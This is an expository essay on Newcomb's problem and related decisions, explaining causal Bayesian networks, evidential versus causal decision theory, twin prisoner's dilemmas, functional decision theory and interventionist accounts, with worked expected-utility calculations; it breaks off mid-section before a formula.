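# Causal Bayesian Networks for Newcomb's Problem and Related Decisions

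## Newcomb's problem, causal networks and two decision rules

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. In it, an agent makes a choice that is strong evidence about something the choice cannot affect. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969 as a case in which two standard principles of rational choice conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the dispute that followed. More realistic cases have the same structure. A gene might cause both a taste for some habit and a disease, so that the habit is a sign of the disease but does no harm. Two prisoners might think so much alike that each one's decision to stay silent is evidence of what the other is doing in a separate cell.

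A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Because it represents both evidence and causal influence, it is convenient for stating exactly what the dispute is about.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor has been right in 99% of past cases. An agent can take an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 ("two-boxing"). The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and has left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this and cares only about the money.

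| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. By a familiar principle, one should never choose a dominated act. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000.

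MacDermott and colleagues apply the 99% accuracy to each choice separately, so the opaque box is full with probability 99% given one-boxing and empty with probability 99% given two-boxing. An overall accuracy of 99% would not guarantee this. If 99 in 100 people took one box, a predictor that filled the box every time would be right 99% of the time, yet every two-boxer would find the million.

### Bayesian networks

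Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, defines a Bayesian network on a directed acyclic graph. The nodes are variables, and following the arrows between them never leads from a variable back to itself. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. Its descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

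The usual teaching example is a garden, which *Exercise: Causal reasoning in the sprinkler network* describes with four true-or-false variables: cloud (C), sprinkler (S), rain (R) and wet grass (W). Arrows run from C to S and R, and from S and R to W. Half of days are cloudy. The sprinkler runs on 50% of clear days and 10% of cloudy ones, while rain falls on 20% of clear days and 80% of cloudy ones. The grass is never wet if there is neither rain nor sprinkler, wet with probability 90% if there is exactly one of them, and wet with probability 99% if there are both.

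These tables fix the probability of every possible state of the garden, because the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(all variables) = product, over every variable V, of P(V | parents of V)

For the garden this comes to

P(C, S, R, W) = P(C) · P(S | C) · P(R | C) · P(W | S, R)

So a cloudy, rainy day with the sprinkler off and the grass wet has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.324 (own calculation, as are all the garden figures below). Four true-or-false variables would ordinarily need 15 separate numbers, but the network needs only nine because some arrows are missing. For instance, no arrow runs from cloud to wet grass, so if we know the state of the sprinkler and the rain, cloud gives no further information about the grass. This is called screening off. X screens off Y from Z when Y gives no further information about Z once we know X.

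To find out whether one variable carries information about another, one looks at the paths between them. A path is a sequence of connected arrows, and it may run along an arrow in either direction. *Probabilistic Causal Models*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, distinguishes three ways in which two arrows can meet at a variable in the middle of a path:

- In a chain, such as C → S → W, information passes until one learns the middle variable. Learning it blocks the path.
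- In a fork, such as S ← C → R, the same holds. A running sprinkler suggests a clear sky, and a clear sky suggests no rain, but someone who has already looked at the sky learns nothing about the rain from the sprinkler.
- In a collider, such as S → W ← R, the rule is reversed. The path carries nothing until one learns the middle variable or one of its descendants, and then it opens.

Observing a collider, the shared effect of two causes, can make independent causes informative about each other. On a cloudy day, the sprinkler is on with probability 10%, whether or not it rains. If someone also sees wet grass, that probability rises to 13%. If she then learns that no rain fell, it rises to 100%, because nothing else in the model could have wetted the grass.

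A path is closed if it is blocked at any point. If every path between two variables is closed, they are independent given what has been observed, whatever numbers the tables contain. An open path usually makes them dependent, although particular numbers can cancel out the dependence.

### Seeing a value and setting it

The arrows in a Bayesian network need not represent causation. A network with an arrow from mud to rain can reproduce the same probabilities as one with an arrow from rain to mud. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 11.1*, use this example to illustrate that every causal network is a Bayesian network, but not every Bayesian network is causal. In a causal Bayesian network, each arrow represents direct causal influence, and this matters when someone intervenes in the system.

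An intervention, written do(A=a), sets a variable from outside. It cuts the arrows into that variable and leaves the variable's causes as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the randomised trial as a practical attempt at this: a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so that education and health insurance no longer do. In the formula, the factor for the variable that someone has set simply drops out. For switching the sprinkler on, Pearl's rule gives

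P(C, R, W | do(S=on)) = P(C) · P(R | C) · P(W | S=on, R)

Intervening to turn the sprinkler on removes the sprinkler's table and leaves every other table unchanged. When we only observe that the sprinkler is on, we keep the whole network and apply ordinary conditional probability.

| | Before either | Sprinkler seen on | Sprinkler switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cloud | 50% | 16.7% | 50% |
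| Probability of rain | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Probability of wet grass | 64.7% | 92.7% | 94.5% |

Seeing the sprinkler running gives evidence about the sky, and therefore about the rain, but turning it on gives no evidence about either. The difference in the last row is smaller. The grass is slightly more likely to be wet when someone turns the sprinkler on than when someone sees it running, because turning it on leaves the chance of rain at 50%.

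The extra information in the middle column comes through the path S ← C → R → W. This is a back-door path, meaning that it starts with an arrow pointing into the variable of interest, here S. Intervening on S deletes that arrow and so removes the path, leaving only S → W, the sprinkler's own effect on the grass.

The same contrast holds when reasoning from effect to cause. Seeing wet grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on from 30% to 43%, but wetting the grass with a bucket leaves it at 30%. Cloud has no parents, so intervening on it cuts no arrows. Seeding the clouds therefore lowers the probability that the sprinkler is on to 10%, just as seeing clouds does.

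### The two rules

Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. The two rules differ over which probabilities to use. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the act. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the act with the highest expected utility under an intervention on the act. With A for the act, O for the agent's observations and U for utility, MacDermott and colleagues write the quantities as follows, apart from small changes of notation:

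EDT: E[U | A=a, O=o]

CDT: E[U | do(A=a), O=o]

Both formulas use the observations in the same way, but they differ in how they treat the agent's own act. An agent that follows EDT treats its act as another observation, like seeing the sprinkler from the window, and judges the act by how good an outcome it indicates. An agent that follows CDT treats the act as something it sets, and judges it by its effects.

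The order of intervention and observation can matter in the second formula. *Probabilistic Causal Models* defines the notation so that the intervention comes before the observation, but an intervention could in principle undo something the agent had observed earlier. This problem does not arise if the agent's act has no influence on what it has already observed.

The do-formula is one way of writing CDT among several. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 that the agent should use the probability that a state *would* obtain if it *were* to act. David Lewis's version of 1981 averages over hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its act, and gives each hypothesis its unconditional probability:

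EU(A) = Σ P(K) · U(K and A), summed over the dependency hypotheses K

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions make the same recommendation in Newcomb's problem and agree generally wherever their background assumptions hold.

### The calculation for Newcomb's problem

Let A be the agent's act and B the content of the opaque box, full or empty. The predictor acted first, so a causal network has no arrow from A to B. MacDermott and colleagues account for the correlation between A and B by adding a common cause, the agent's predisposition to take one box or two. This is one of several ways to draw the connection, and it creates an open back-door path from A through the predisposition to B. Let utility equal dollars, and let the agent have no observation O that bears on B, so that O drops out of both formulas.

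For EDT the back-door path stays open, and the act changes the probability of a full box (own calculation, by the method that *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, applies to a 95% predictor):

E[U | one box] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E[U | two boxes] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The expected utility of one-boxing is $979,000 higher. EDT would still favour one-boxing if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor is equally accurate for both choices, the expected utilities are equal at 50.05% accuracy, so any higher accuracy is enough (own calculation).

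For CDT the intervention cuts the arrow from the predisposition to the act. The probability of a full box is then the same number p whichever act the agent considers:

E[U | do(one box)] = p × $1,000,000

E[U | do(two boxes)] = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one at every value of p, so the agent can choose without knowing p. But p does affect how much the agent expects to win. If the agent is 50% confident that it will take one box, p is 0.5, and one box is worth $500,000 and two are worth $501,000. If it is practically certain that it will take both, p falls to about 0.01, and the values are about $10,000 and $11,000 (own calculation). A convinced two-boxer who follows CDT therefore expects the same $11,000 that EDT assigns to two-boxing. The two rules differ in the value they assign to one-boxing, which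 is $10,000 under CDT, because p is held fixed, and $990,000 under EDT.

People who favour one-boxing point out that EDT agents nearly always leave as millionaires, while CDT agents hardly ever do. This challenge is known as "Why ain'cha rich?". *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual reply, which compares the problem to air travel. Business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket will not make anyone rich. Likewise, on this view, the one-boxers were lucky in what the predictor put before them, and each of them passed up a further $1,000.

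The same chapter includes an argument for two-boxing in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so the agent can take both without waiting for the advice. This argument is compelling to anyone who already thinks that the contents should be held fixed while the agent compares its acts, but that assumes CDT's way of comparing them. The argument from wealth compares average winnings given each act, as EDT does. So neither argument is a neutral test of the rules. Some causal decision theorists partly accept the argument from wealth. They agree that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor looks, but maintain that two-boxing is still the rational act once the boxes are in place.

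### The same model for both rules

This comparison easily becomes unfair if CDT is given a causal graph and EDT a list of conditional probabilities, and nobody checks that the two are consistent. Suppose the graph for Newcomb's problem has only two arrows, one from the act (A) to the utility and one from the content of the box (B) to the utility. The only path between A and B then runs through the utility, which is an unobserved collider, so the path is blocked and A and B are independent. No choice of numbers for this graph can yield a predictor who is right 99% of the time about both acts. An agent that followed EDT with this network would find a full box equally likely whichever act it chose, and would take both boxes, as CDT also recommends. If EDT is given the 99% figures separately, the two rules recommend different acts, but they are being applied to different problems.

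The opposite mistake is to draw a causal arrow from the act to the content of the box. A network with this arrow can reproduce the 99% figures exactly. MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the decision to the prediction in their plain Bayesian network of the problem, but warn that it is not causal. If it were read as causal, it would remain after an intervention on the act, so CDT would also value one box at $990,000 and two at $11,000, and would recommend one-boxing as EDT does. The probabilities that EDT uses rule out the first graph but are consistent with both this one and the graph with a common cause, so choosing between those two requires a judgement about what influenced the predictor.

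## How the choice and the prediction are connected in the graph

A network for Newcomb's problem has to connect the agent's act with the content of the opaque box. Authors have done this in at least four ways: with an arrow that has no causal meaning, or through a variable for the agent's disposition, its policy, or the output of its algorithm. If the probabilities are the same on all four graphs, EDT recommends taking one box on each. The effect of an intervention depends on the arrows and on which variable the agent intervenes on.

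A again stands for the act, B for the content of the opaque box, and U for utility. The predictor fills the box exactly when it predicts one-boxing, so B can also stand for the prediction.

### An arrow without causal meaning

The simplest network is the plain Bayesian one, in which a non-causal arrow from the choice (A) to the prediction (B) represents the predictor's accuracy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that reversing the arrow would not make it causal either, because changing the prediction would not change what the agent does.

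This network is enough for EDT, which needs only conditional probabilities. An agent could estimate them by watching similar people face the boxes and noting what they took and won. CDT needs to know what would happen under an intervention, and MacDermott and colleagues describe a randomised trial that would show this. An experimenter finds similar agents, randomly assigns each one an act and records the winnings. The assignment has to come from outside the system, so that the predictor could not have foreseen it. People told to take one box would then find the million no more often than people told to take both, so a causal network cannot have an arrow from A to B.

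Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two classic arguments presuppose different networks, and that the paradox comes from mixing them up. (Benford had often discussed the problem with Newcomb himself.) The probability of an act and a prediction together can be written in two ways:

P(A, B) = P(B | A) · P(A)

P(A, B) = P(A | B) · P(B)

Both equations hold for any probabilities, so the two arguments disagree over who controls which factor. In the argument for one-boxing, the predictor controls P(B | A), which is its accuracy, and the agent controls only P(A). If the predictor is perfect, the agent does best to make one-boxing certain, and collects $1,000,000. In the argument for two-boxing, the predictor controls P(B) and the agent controls P(A | B). The agent cannot see into the box, so it must act the same way whether the box is full or empty.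 Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, whatever P(B) is.

Wolpert and Benford prove that these two descriptions are incompatible. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α whichever act the agent chooses, where α is more than one half, and the agent takes one box with probability z. When the box is full, the odds that the agent takes one box rather than two are αz to (1 − α)(1 − z). When it is empty, they are (1 − α)z to α(1 − z). The act is independent of the prediction only if these odds are equal. Unless z is 0 or 1, that requires α² = (1 − α)², which is impossible for α above one half. For example, if the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent takes one box half the time, the agent takes one box in 99% of cases when the box is full and 1% when it is empty (own calculation).

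The proof works for any α above one half, and Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. They say the order of events is irrelevant too, so the predictor could look at the choice after the agent has made it. One-boxers would then be assuming that the predictor can see their choice, and two-boxers that they can hide it completely.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal rejects the claim that the problem is ambiguous in this way. He replies that making the act independent of the prediction removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. He adds that the prediction can depend on the act probabilistically without depending on it causally, so someone who reasons causally can accept that the predictor is skilled.

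Neal seems to be right about this. In a graph where the act and the prediction have a common cause, the prediction matches the act 99% of the time when the agent acts in the ordinary way, and is independent of the act when someone sets the act from outside. The one-boxer relies on the first property and the two-boxer on the second, and the same network has both. Wolpert and Benford deliberately avoid causal notions, so they cannot distinguish observing the act from setting it. They are still right that one has to specify the network before calculating expected utility.

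### The agent's disposition

The graph with a common cause, used earlier to calculate the expected utilities, has only causal arrows. The agent's disposition inclines it towards an act and also leaves some trace that the predictor can read. Both links must be very reliable for the predictor to be highly accurate. Suppose that half of agents have each disposition, that the act follows the disposition with probability q, and that the prediction matches the disposition with probability r. The prediction then matches the act with probability qr + (1 − q)(1 − r), which is at most q when q is above one half. So a 99% accurate predictor is possible only if agents follow their dispositions at least 99% of the time, and if the two links are equally reliable, each must hold about 99.5% of the time (own calculation). This close connection between disposition and act will matter for whether a choice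 counts as an intervention.

The graph also doesn't determine which variable the agent should regard itself as setting. *Decision theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about Pearl's method in general. The agent could regard itself as setting its act, or as setting its "innards", the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. Setting the act breaks its link with the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes. Setting the innards keeps the arrows from them to the act and the prediction, so it affects both, and the agent takes one box.

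Suppose that the act always follows the disposition and that the predictor reads the disposition correctly 99% of the time. An intervention that makes the agent a one-boxer then has an expected payoff of $990,000, and one that makes it a two-boxer has an expected payoff of $11,000 (own calculation). EDT gives the same figures, but here they come from an ordinary causal calculation. The obvious objection is that an agent standing in front of the boxes can no longer choose the circuitry that the predictor examined.

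### Spohn's argument for one-boxing

Wolfgang Spohn, who had defended two-boxing since 1976, argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box, because the usual graph leaves out the decision. He separates the decision, D, from the act, A. The decision is the whole state of belief and desire that gives rise to the agent's intention, and it is the only direct cause of the act.

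Ellery Eells had already drawn a graph with such a variable in 1982. In his graph, some unknown factor X influences the prediction directly and influences the act only through the decision:

X → D → A, and X → B

Agents know their state of mind when they decide. Once D is known, the act gives no further information about X, and so none about the prediction. Two-boxing is then best even for an agent that uses conditional probabilities.

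Spohn suggests that no separate factor X is needed, because the decision could itself be the common cause:

D → A, and D → B

Deciding now to take one box causes the agent to give up $1,000, but it also makes the predictor likely to put $1,000,000 in that box. A causal decision theorist who evaluates the decision by its effects should therefore decide to take one box and do so when the time comes.

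Spohn thinks his case is clearer in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for forming the intention, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of illness and no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the money depends only on the scan. At noon there is no longer any reason to drink, so it seems that nobody who foresees this can form the intention. If the person decides only at noon, the decision has no influence on the scan, and it is best not to drink. If the person decides before midnight, the decision causes both the scan result and the drinking, and it is best to decide to drink, because $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. Spohn counts someone as having decided only if they do not intend to reconsider and do not even entertain the possibility.

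Spohn's view still differs from EDT. Suppose that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Spohn agrees with other causal decision theorists that a person with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire instead caused cancer by some route other than smoking, it would be better not to have the desire, and he thinks a rational person would neither want to smoke nor do so. In his view, a correlation between an act and something it does not cause matters only when the decision itself produces the correlation.

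Spohn also wants the usual kind of graph, which has no variable for the decision, to give the same answer. Deleting a common cause from a network leaves its effects correlated, and his general method is to add an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. In Newcomb's problem the prediction B comes before the act A, so the new arrow would run from B to A. An intervention on A would cut that arrow, and the agent would again take both boxes. Spohn therefore stipulates that the arrow must run from the act to the other effect, whatever their order in time. He calls this a "shadow arrow" that stands for the deleted common cause, and he denies that it represents backward causation. His reason for the stipulation is that the timing of the decision's other effects makes no difference to the causal structure.

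This stipulation decides which act the smaller graph favours, so a critic could reasonably call it ad hoc. The graph that includes the decision supports one-boxing without the stipulation, assuming only that the agent should evaluate its decision rather than its act and that the decision comes early enough to influence the predictor.

The assumption about timing is hard to accept. In the usual story, the agent starts to think about the boxes after the predictor has finished, so a decision made then could influence the prediction only backwards in time. Spohn replies that the agent may have been a committed one-boxer all along and may discover this by deliberating. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks they can have commitments they have never thought about too. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his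 account.

Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a quite different conclusion. His own statement of the problem gives participants ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. If they can change their minds in that time, the predictor detected an earlier inclination, and the graph should have separate variables for this inclination and the final decision. The toxin puzzle does not have this difficulty, because the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision.

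### Mechanised networks

A disposition is a rather vague thing to put in a network. MacDermott and colleagues replace it with a more general device, the mechanised causal Bayesian network, in which probability tables become variables. The definition has three parts:

- The network is a causal Bayesian network whose variables fall into two groups, object-level variables and mechanism-level variables.
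- Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism-level parent, its mechanism, written here as M_V.
- The value of M_V sets the table P(V | the object-level parents of V).

For a garden sprinkler, the mechanism would be the timer setting, which determines how often the sprinkler runs on clear and cloudy days. The ordinary network represents those frequencies. The mechanism of an agent's act is the agent's policy. If the agent has no relevant observation, its policy is very simple, such as "take one box" or "take both".

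Mechanisms can influence each other, and this is how the prediction comes to match the act. In Newcomb's problem the predictor adapts its procedure to the agent's policy, so an arrow runs from M_A to M_B. If the policy is to take one box, M_B takes the value "fill the box with probability 99%". If the policy is to take both, M_B takes the value "fill the box with probability 1%". The network needs no further common cause, because act and content are already connected by a back-door path:

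A ← M_A → M_B → B

Under EDT this path stays open, and the agent takes one box. Under CDT the intervention cuts M_A → A, and the agent takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues also consider a version of CDT that intervenes on the policy. This changes the act and the prediction together, so the agent takes one box. They class this version as updateless because it ignores the agent's current observation. Ignoring the observation makes no difference here, but it does when the agent can see into both boxes.

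The policy has the same place in this graph as the disposition had in the earlier one, and setting it has the same result. But the policy has a precise definition, and an experimenter could in principle measure the effect of setting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that the trial for ordinary CDT can be adapted by randomly assigning policies instead of acts. In Newcomb's problem, the experimenter would have to assign the policies before the predictor examined the agents.

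### The twin prisoner's dilemma

It is not always clear what setting a policy would change. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against another agent with identical source code. Each of them cooperates or defects without communicating. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs for the agent:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
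| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The twins are certain to act alike, so under EDT, cooperation is worth 2 and defection is worth 1. Under CDT, the twin cooperates with some probability p that the agent's act cannot change. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is.

Let T be the twin's act and M_T the twin's policy. The agent's policy M_A could mean two things, according to MacDermott and colleagues, and each gives a different graph. On a physical reading, M_A is what results when this particular machine compiles the agent's source code. Someone who altered that result would change the agent and leave the twin alone. The two policies match because they have a common cause, the source code S:

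M_A ← S → M_T

On a logical reading, M_A is what the source code compiles to wherever it occurs. Changing it would change the twin as well, so the graph has a direct arrow:

M_A → M_T

EDT recommends cooperation on both graphs, because in each one information passes from the agent's act to the twin's act. An agent that intervenes on its policy defects on the physical graph, because the intervention on M_A cuts the arrow from S and leaves the twin's policy unchanged. It cooperates on the logical graph, because the twin's policy changes along with its own.

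| What the agent does in its calculation | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on its act (EDT) | One box | Cooperate |
| Intervenes on its act (CDT) | Two boxes | Defect |
| Intervenes on its policy, physical graph | One box | Defect |
| Intervenes on its policy, logical graph | One box | Cooperate |

An agent that evaluates whole policies can take one box in Newcomb's problem without any unusual notion of causation, because its policy physically influences the predictor. To cooperate with a twin, the agent also has to treat the twin's policy as an effect of its own policy, even though neither physically influences the other.

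### A node for the output of an algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory puts a logical variable of this kind in the network. *Timeless decision theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) presents the theory as an extension of causal decision networks in which the agent regards itself as a computation that may be running in several places. Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* outlines the procedure. The network includes variables for the unknown outputs of known computations. The agent conditions on the known starting state of its own decision computation, then intervenes on the variable for that computation's output.

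Such variables represent a kind of uncertainty that the physical graph leaves out. Suppose an agent has read all the source code it shares with its twin. The value of S is now known, which blocks the path through the fork M_A ← S → M_T, so the agent's act should carry no further information about the twin's. But the agent may still not know what the code will output. In the version by MacDermott and colleagues, it can find out only by making its decision, and it then also learns what its twin will do. A variable L for the code's output, with arrows to both acts, captures this dependence.

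The same variable, L, can represent the link between the choice and the prediction in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works out what the agent's algorithm will do, L has arrows to both A and B. Setting L to "one box" changes the act and the prediction together, so the agent takes one box.

The theory differs from EDT because it does not count every correlation as an effect. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent draws no conclusions about the causes of its output when it considers different outputs. If a gene causes both a harmless habit and a disease, the disease is not an effect of the algorithm's output, so the agent has no reason to give up the habit. Yudkowsky therefore claims that the theory agrees with causal decision theory on problems of this type and also recommends one-boxing and cooperation between twins.

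*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a successor to this theory. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an agent following functional decision theory chooses how it would like every instance of its decision function to behave. They reconstruct the theory as CDT with two changes: the agent intervenes on its policy without conditioning on its observation, and the graph represents logical causation.

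The two players need not be perfect copies. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. In the graph they want, the opponent's act has one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a separate source of randomness. Cooperation is then worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defection is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time (own calculation).

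### The effects of a logical intervention

Drawing an arrow from an algorithm to everything that computes its output is much easier than working out which arrows belong in the graph. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, even if the code was disguised or in a different programming language. Finding exact copies would not be enough, because another agent might act on a rough model of the first, or run a program that tends to give the same answers without referring to the first agent at all. A complete graph would have to show how a different output from the agent's algorithm would affect each of these.

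They also consider replacing the graph with a search for mathematical proofs. The procedure starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that some policy would lead to it. If it finds none, it moves on to the next best outcome.

This can go wrong even in simple cases. Suppose a program always outputs "low", and that "high" would pay 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. One can prove that the program does not output "medium". In standard logic a false statement implies every other statement, so one can also prove that if the program outputs "medium", it receives 3. The procedure may then select "medium" as the best policy. This particular error does not arise when the procedure evaluates its own choice, but Soares and Fallenstein think it casts doubt on the general approach of inferring what would happen from logical implications. The procedure also requires determining whether a proof exists,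 which no ordinary computer can always do.

An experiment cannot fill the gap. To learn the effect of a physical intervention on a policy, one can give different policies to different agents and observe the results. But nobody can make a fixed piece of source code compile differently everywhere while the code and the rules of compilation stay the same. Replacing the code in both twins is still a physical intervention on two machines. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how an agent that follows functional decision theory could find out what it needs to know.

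They suggest that an updateless version of EDT may be an adequate substitute. It conditions on the policy instead of intervening on it, so it needs only observed frequencies, such as how often agents with the same code have acted alike. In their view, it seems to disagree with functional decision theory only in problems that some philosophers consider badly defined, such as the one with the gene and the harmless habit. The answer in those problems depends on whether the disease is a logical effect of the agent's policy or only correlated with it, and nobody has described an observation or experiment that would settle this.

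## Whether a choice counts as an intervention

CDT evaluates an act as if something outside the agent had set it. But an agent in front of the boxes makes the choice itself, and this may not break the link between its disposition and its act. Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists is about whether a choice counts as an intervention.

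On their view, everyone can use the same formula, expected utility conditional on some event. One can condition on an event E, such as taking one box, or on a different event I, an action that brings E about. Conditioning on E gives the recommendations of EDT, and conditioning on I gives those of CDT. The two sides would then agree about rational choice but disagree about what happens causally when someone decides. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, traces a family of theories known as interventionist decision theory back to this proposal.

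### Adding an intervention node

The proposal adds an intervention node, I, to the graph where the agent's disposition is the common cause of the act (A) and the content of the box (B). The node has three settings. At "off", the act depends on the disposition as before. At "one box" or "two boxes", the node fixes the act, whatever the disposition is.

I → A ← disposition → B

Nothing else in the graph influences the node I, and it influences other variables only through A. The only path from I to B therefore has a collider at A, so the setting of the node gives no information about the prediction. We can infer the act from the setting, but the act is then no evidence about the disposition, because the node would have produced the same act under either disposition.

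Suppose that half of agents have each disposition, that the act always follows the disposition when the node is off, and that the predictor reads the disposition correctly 99% of the time. These assumptions give the following conditional expected utilities (own calculation).

| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Node off, conditioning on the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Node on, conditioning on its setting | $500,000 | $501,000 |

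The first row repeats the earlier EDT figures, and the second repeats the CDT figures for a box that is full with probability 0.5. Both rows now come from ordinary conditional probabilities in a single network. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber defends the more general thesis that one can regard the probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

Whether the node stands for anything real depends on what else causes the act. A causal graph may omit a cause that influences only one of its variables, because such a cause creates no correlation between the graph's variables. Modellers collect these omitted causes in an "error term" for that variable. According to Reuben Stern's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016), an agent can regard itself as intervening only if it believes that its act has omitted causes of this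 kind and that the intention it forms by deliberating is one of them. Mixed-strategy implementability, a related assumption about independence, matters later in determining when EDT and CDT agree.

### Crystal balls and time travellers

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, adopts Glymour and Meek's idea that causal decision theory should be understood through interventions, and extends it to "exotic" situations with crystal balls or time travellers. He calls his position causal decision metatheory. Stern explains in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* that, on this view, anyone facing a decision problem should use a causal model to state their assumptions about its causal structure and the question they are asking.

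In an exotic choice, the agent already has evidence about an effect of its choice. For example, a crystal ball might show the outcome in advance, or a time traveller who sets out to save the library of Alexandria might already know that its books were lost. Here an intervention node no longer guarantees the causal answer.

Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, gives an example. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause this, and so can a genetic condition, but the baby's prognosis is much better if smoking is the cause. The woman would find smoking slightly unpleasant. With S for smoking, W for the baby's weight and G for the genetic condition, the graph is

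I → S → W ← G

The oracle has revealed W, which is a collider, so the path between I and G is open. Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, and that a baby is underweight exactly when it has the condition or its mother smokes. Given that the baby will be underweight, the probability that it has the condition is 10% if the woman intervenes to smoke and 100% if she intervenes not to smoke (own calculation). Conditioning on the intervention therefore gives her a reason to smoke, although smoking cannot change her baby's genes.

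Stern's remedy is to update on an intervention that makes the baby underweight, instead of on the weight itself. This cuts the arrows into W, so the probability of the condition stays at 10% whatever she does. But she must also treat the low weight as if it had an outside cause, even though the oracle may have foreseen the effect of her own choice. Stern thinks the remedy is justified only on a conception of choice he takes from Frank Ramsey, on which a genuine choice gives the chooser no evidence about anything she already regards as settled.

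### Whether Newcomb's problem leaves room to intervene

Newcomb's problem is not exotic in this sense, but the agent may still be unable to intervene. Stern argues in his dissertation that whether the agent can intervene depends on details the usual story leaves out. He published the argument in *Decision and Intervention* (2019).

Suppose first that the predictor is perfect, meaning it would be right in every possible case as well as every actual one. If the act had a cause omitted from the model, that cause could make the act differ from the prediction. So there can be no such cause, and intervention is impossible.

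An agent may be unable to intervene even if the predictor makes mistakes. Stern imagines a predictor that is right 95% of the time and whose errors are irreducibly random. Each act then has a 95% chance of matching the prediction, and no decision could change that chance. He also imagines a predictor that fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. These errors have a cause, but the agent, who does not control the air pressure, should still be certain of not intervening. Stern recommends one-boxing in all three cases.

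An agent's choice could be an intervention if the agent's own decision could be one of the causes of the predictor's errors. An agent that knows how often the predictor errs but not why may therefore be unsure whether its choice is an intervention. In one of Stern's examples, ten out of 100 subjects have temporarily acquired, without knowing it, a free will that makes their choices independent of their past. The predictor is right about the other 90 and, by luck, about five of these ten, so it is right 95% of the time. A subject who knows this should be 10% confident that their choice is an intervention.

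Stern thinks an agent that cannot intervene still has something to decide, though some philosophers would say it doesn't. Stern quotes Michael Dummett, who thought that the thought "my choice is not really open" might fill someone with despair but would not excuse them from deciding. The agent doesn't know which act it will perform, but it knows that it will do whatever it decides, so its decision rules out one of two outcomes that are still possible as far as it knows.

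### The credence at which the recommendation changes

Let c be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that its choice is an intervention. The simplest rule for an uncertain agent is to average the two expected utilities, giving weight c to the causal one and 1 − c to the evidential one. Stern considers this rule under the name "hybridized decision theory". Let p again be the probability, apart from any choice, that the box is full, and suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time when the agent is not intervening:

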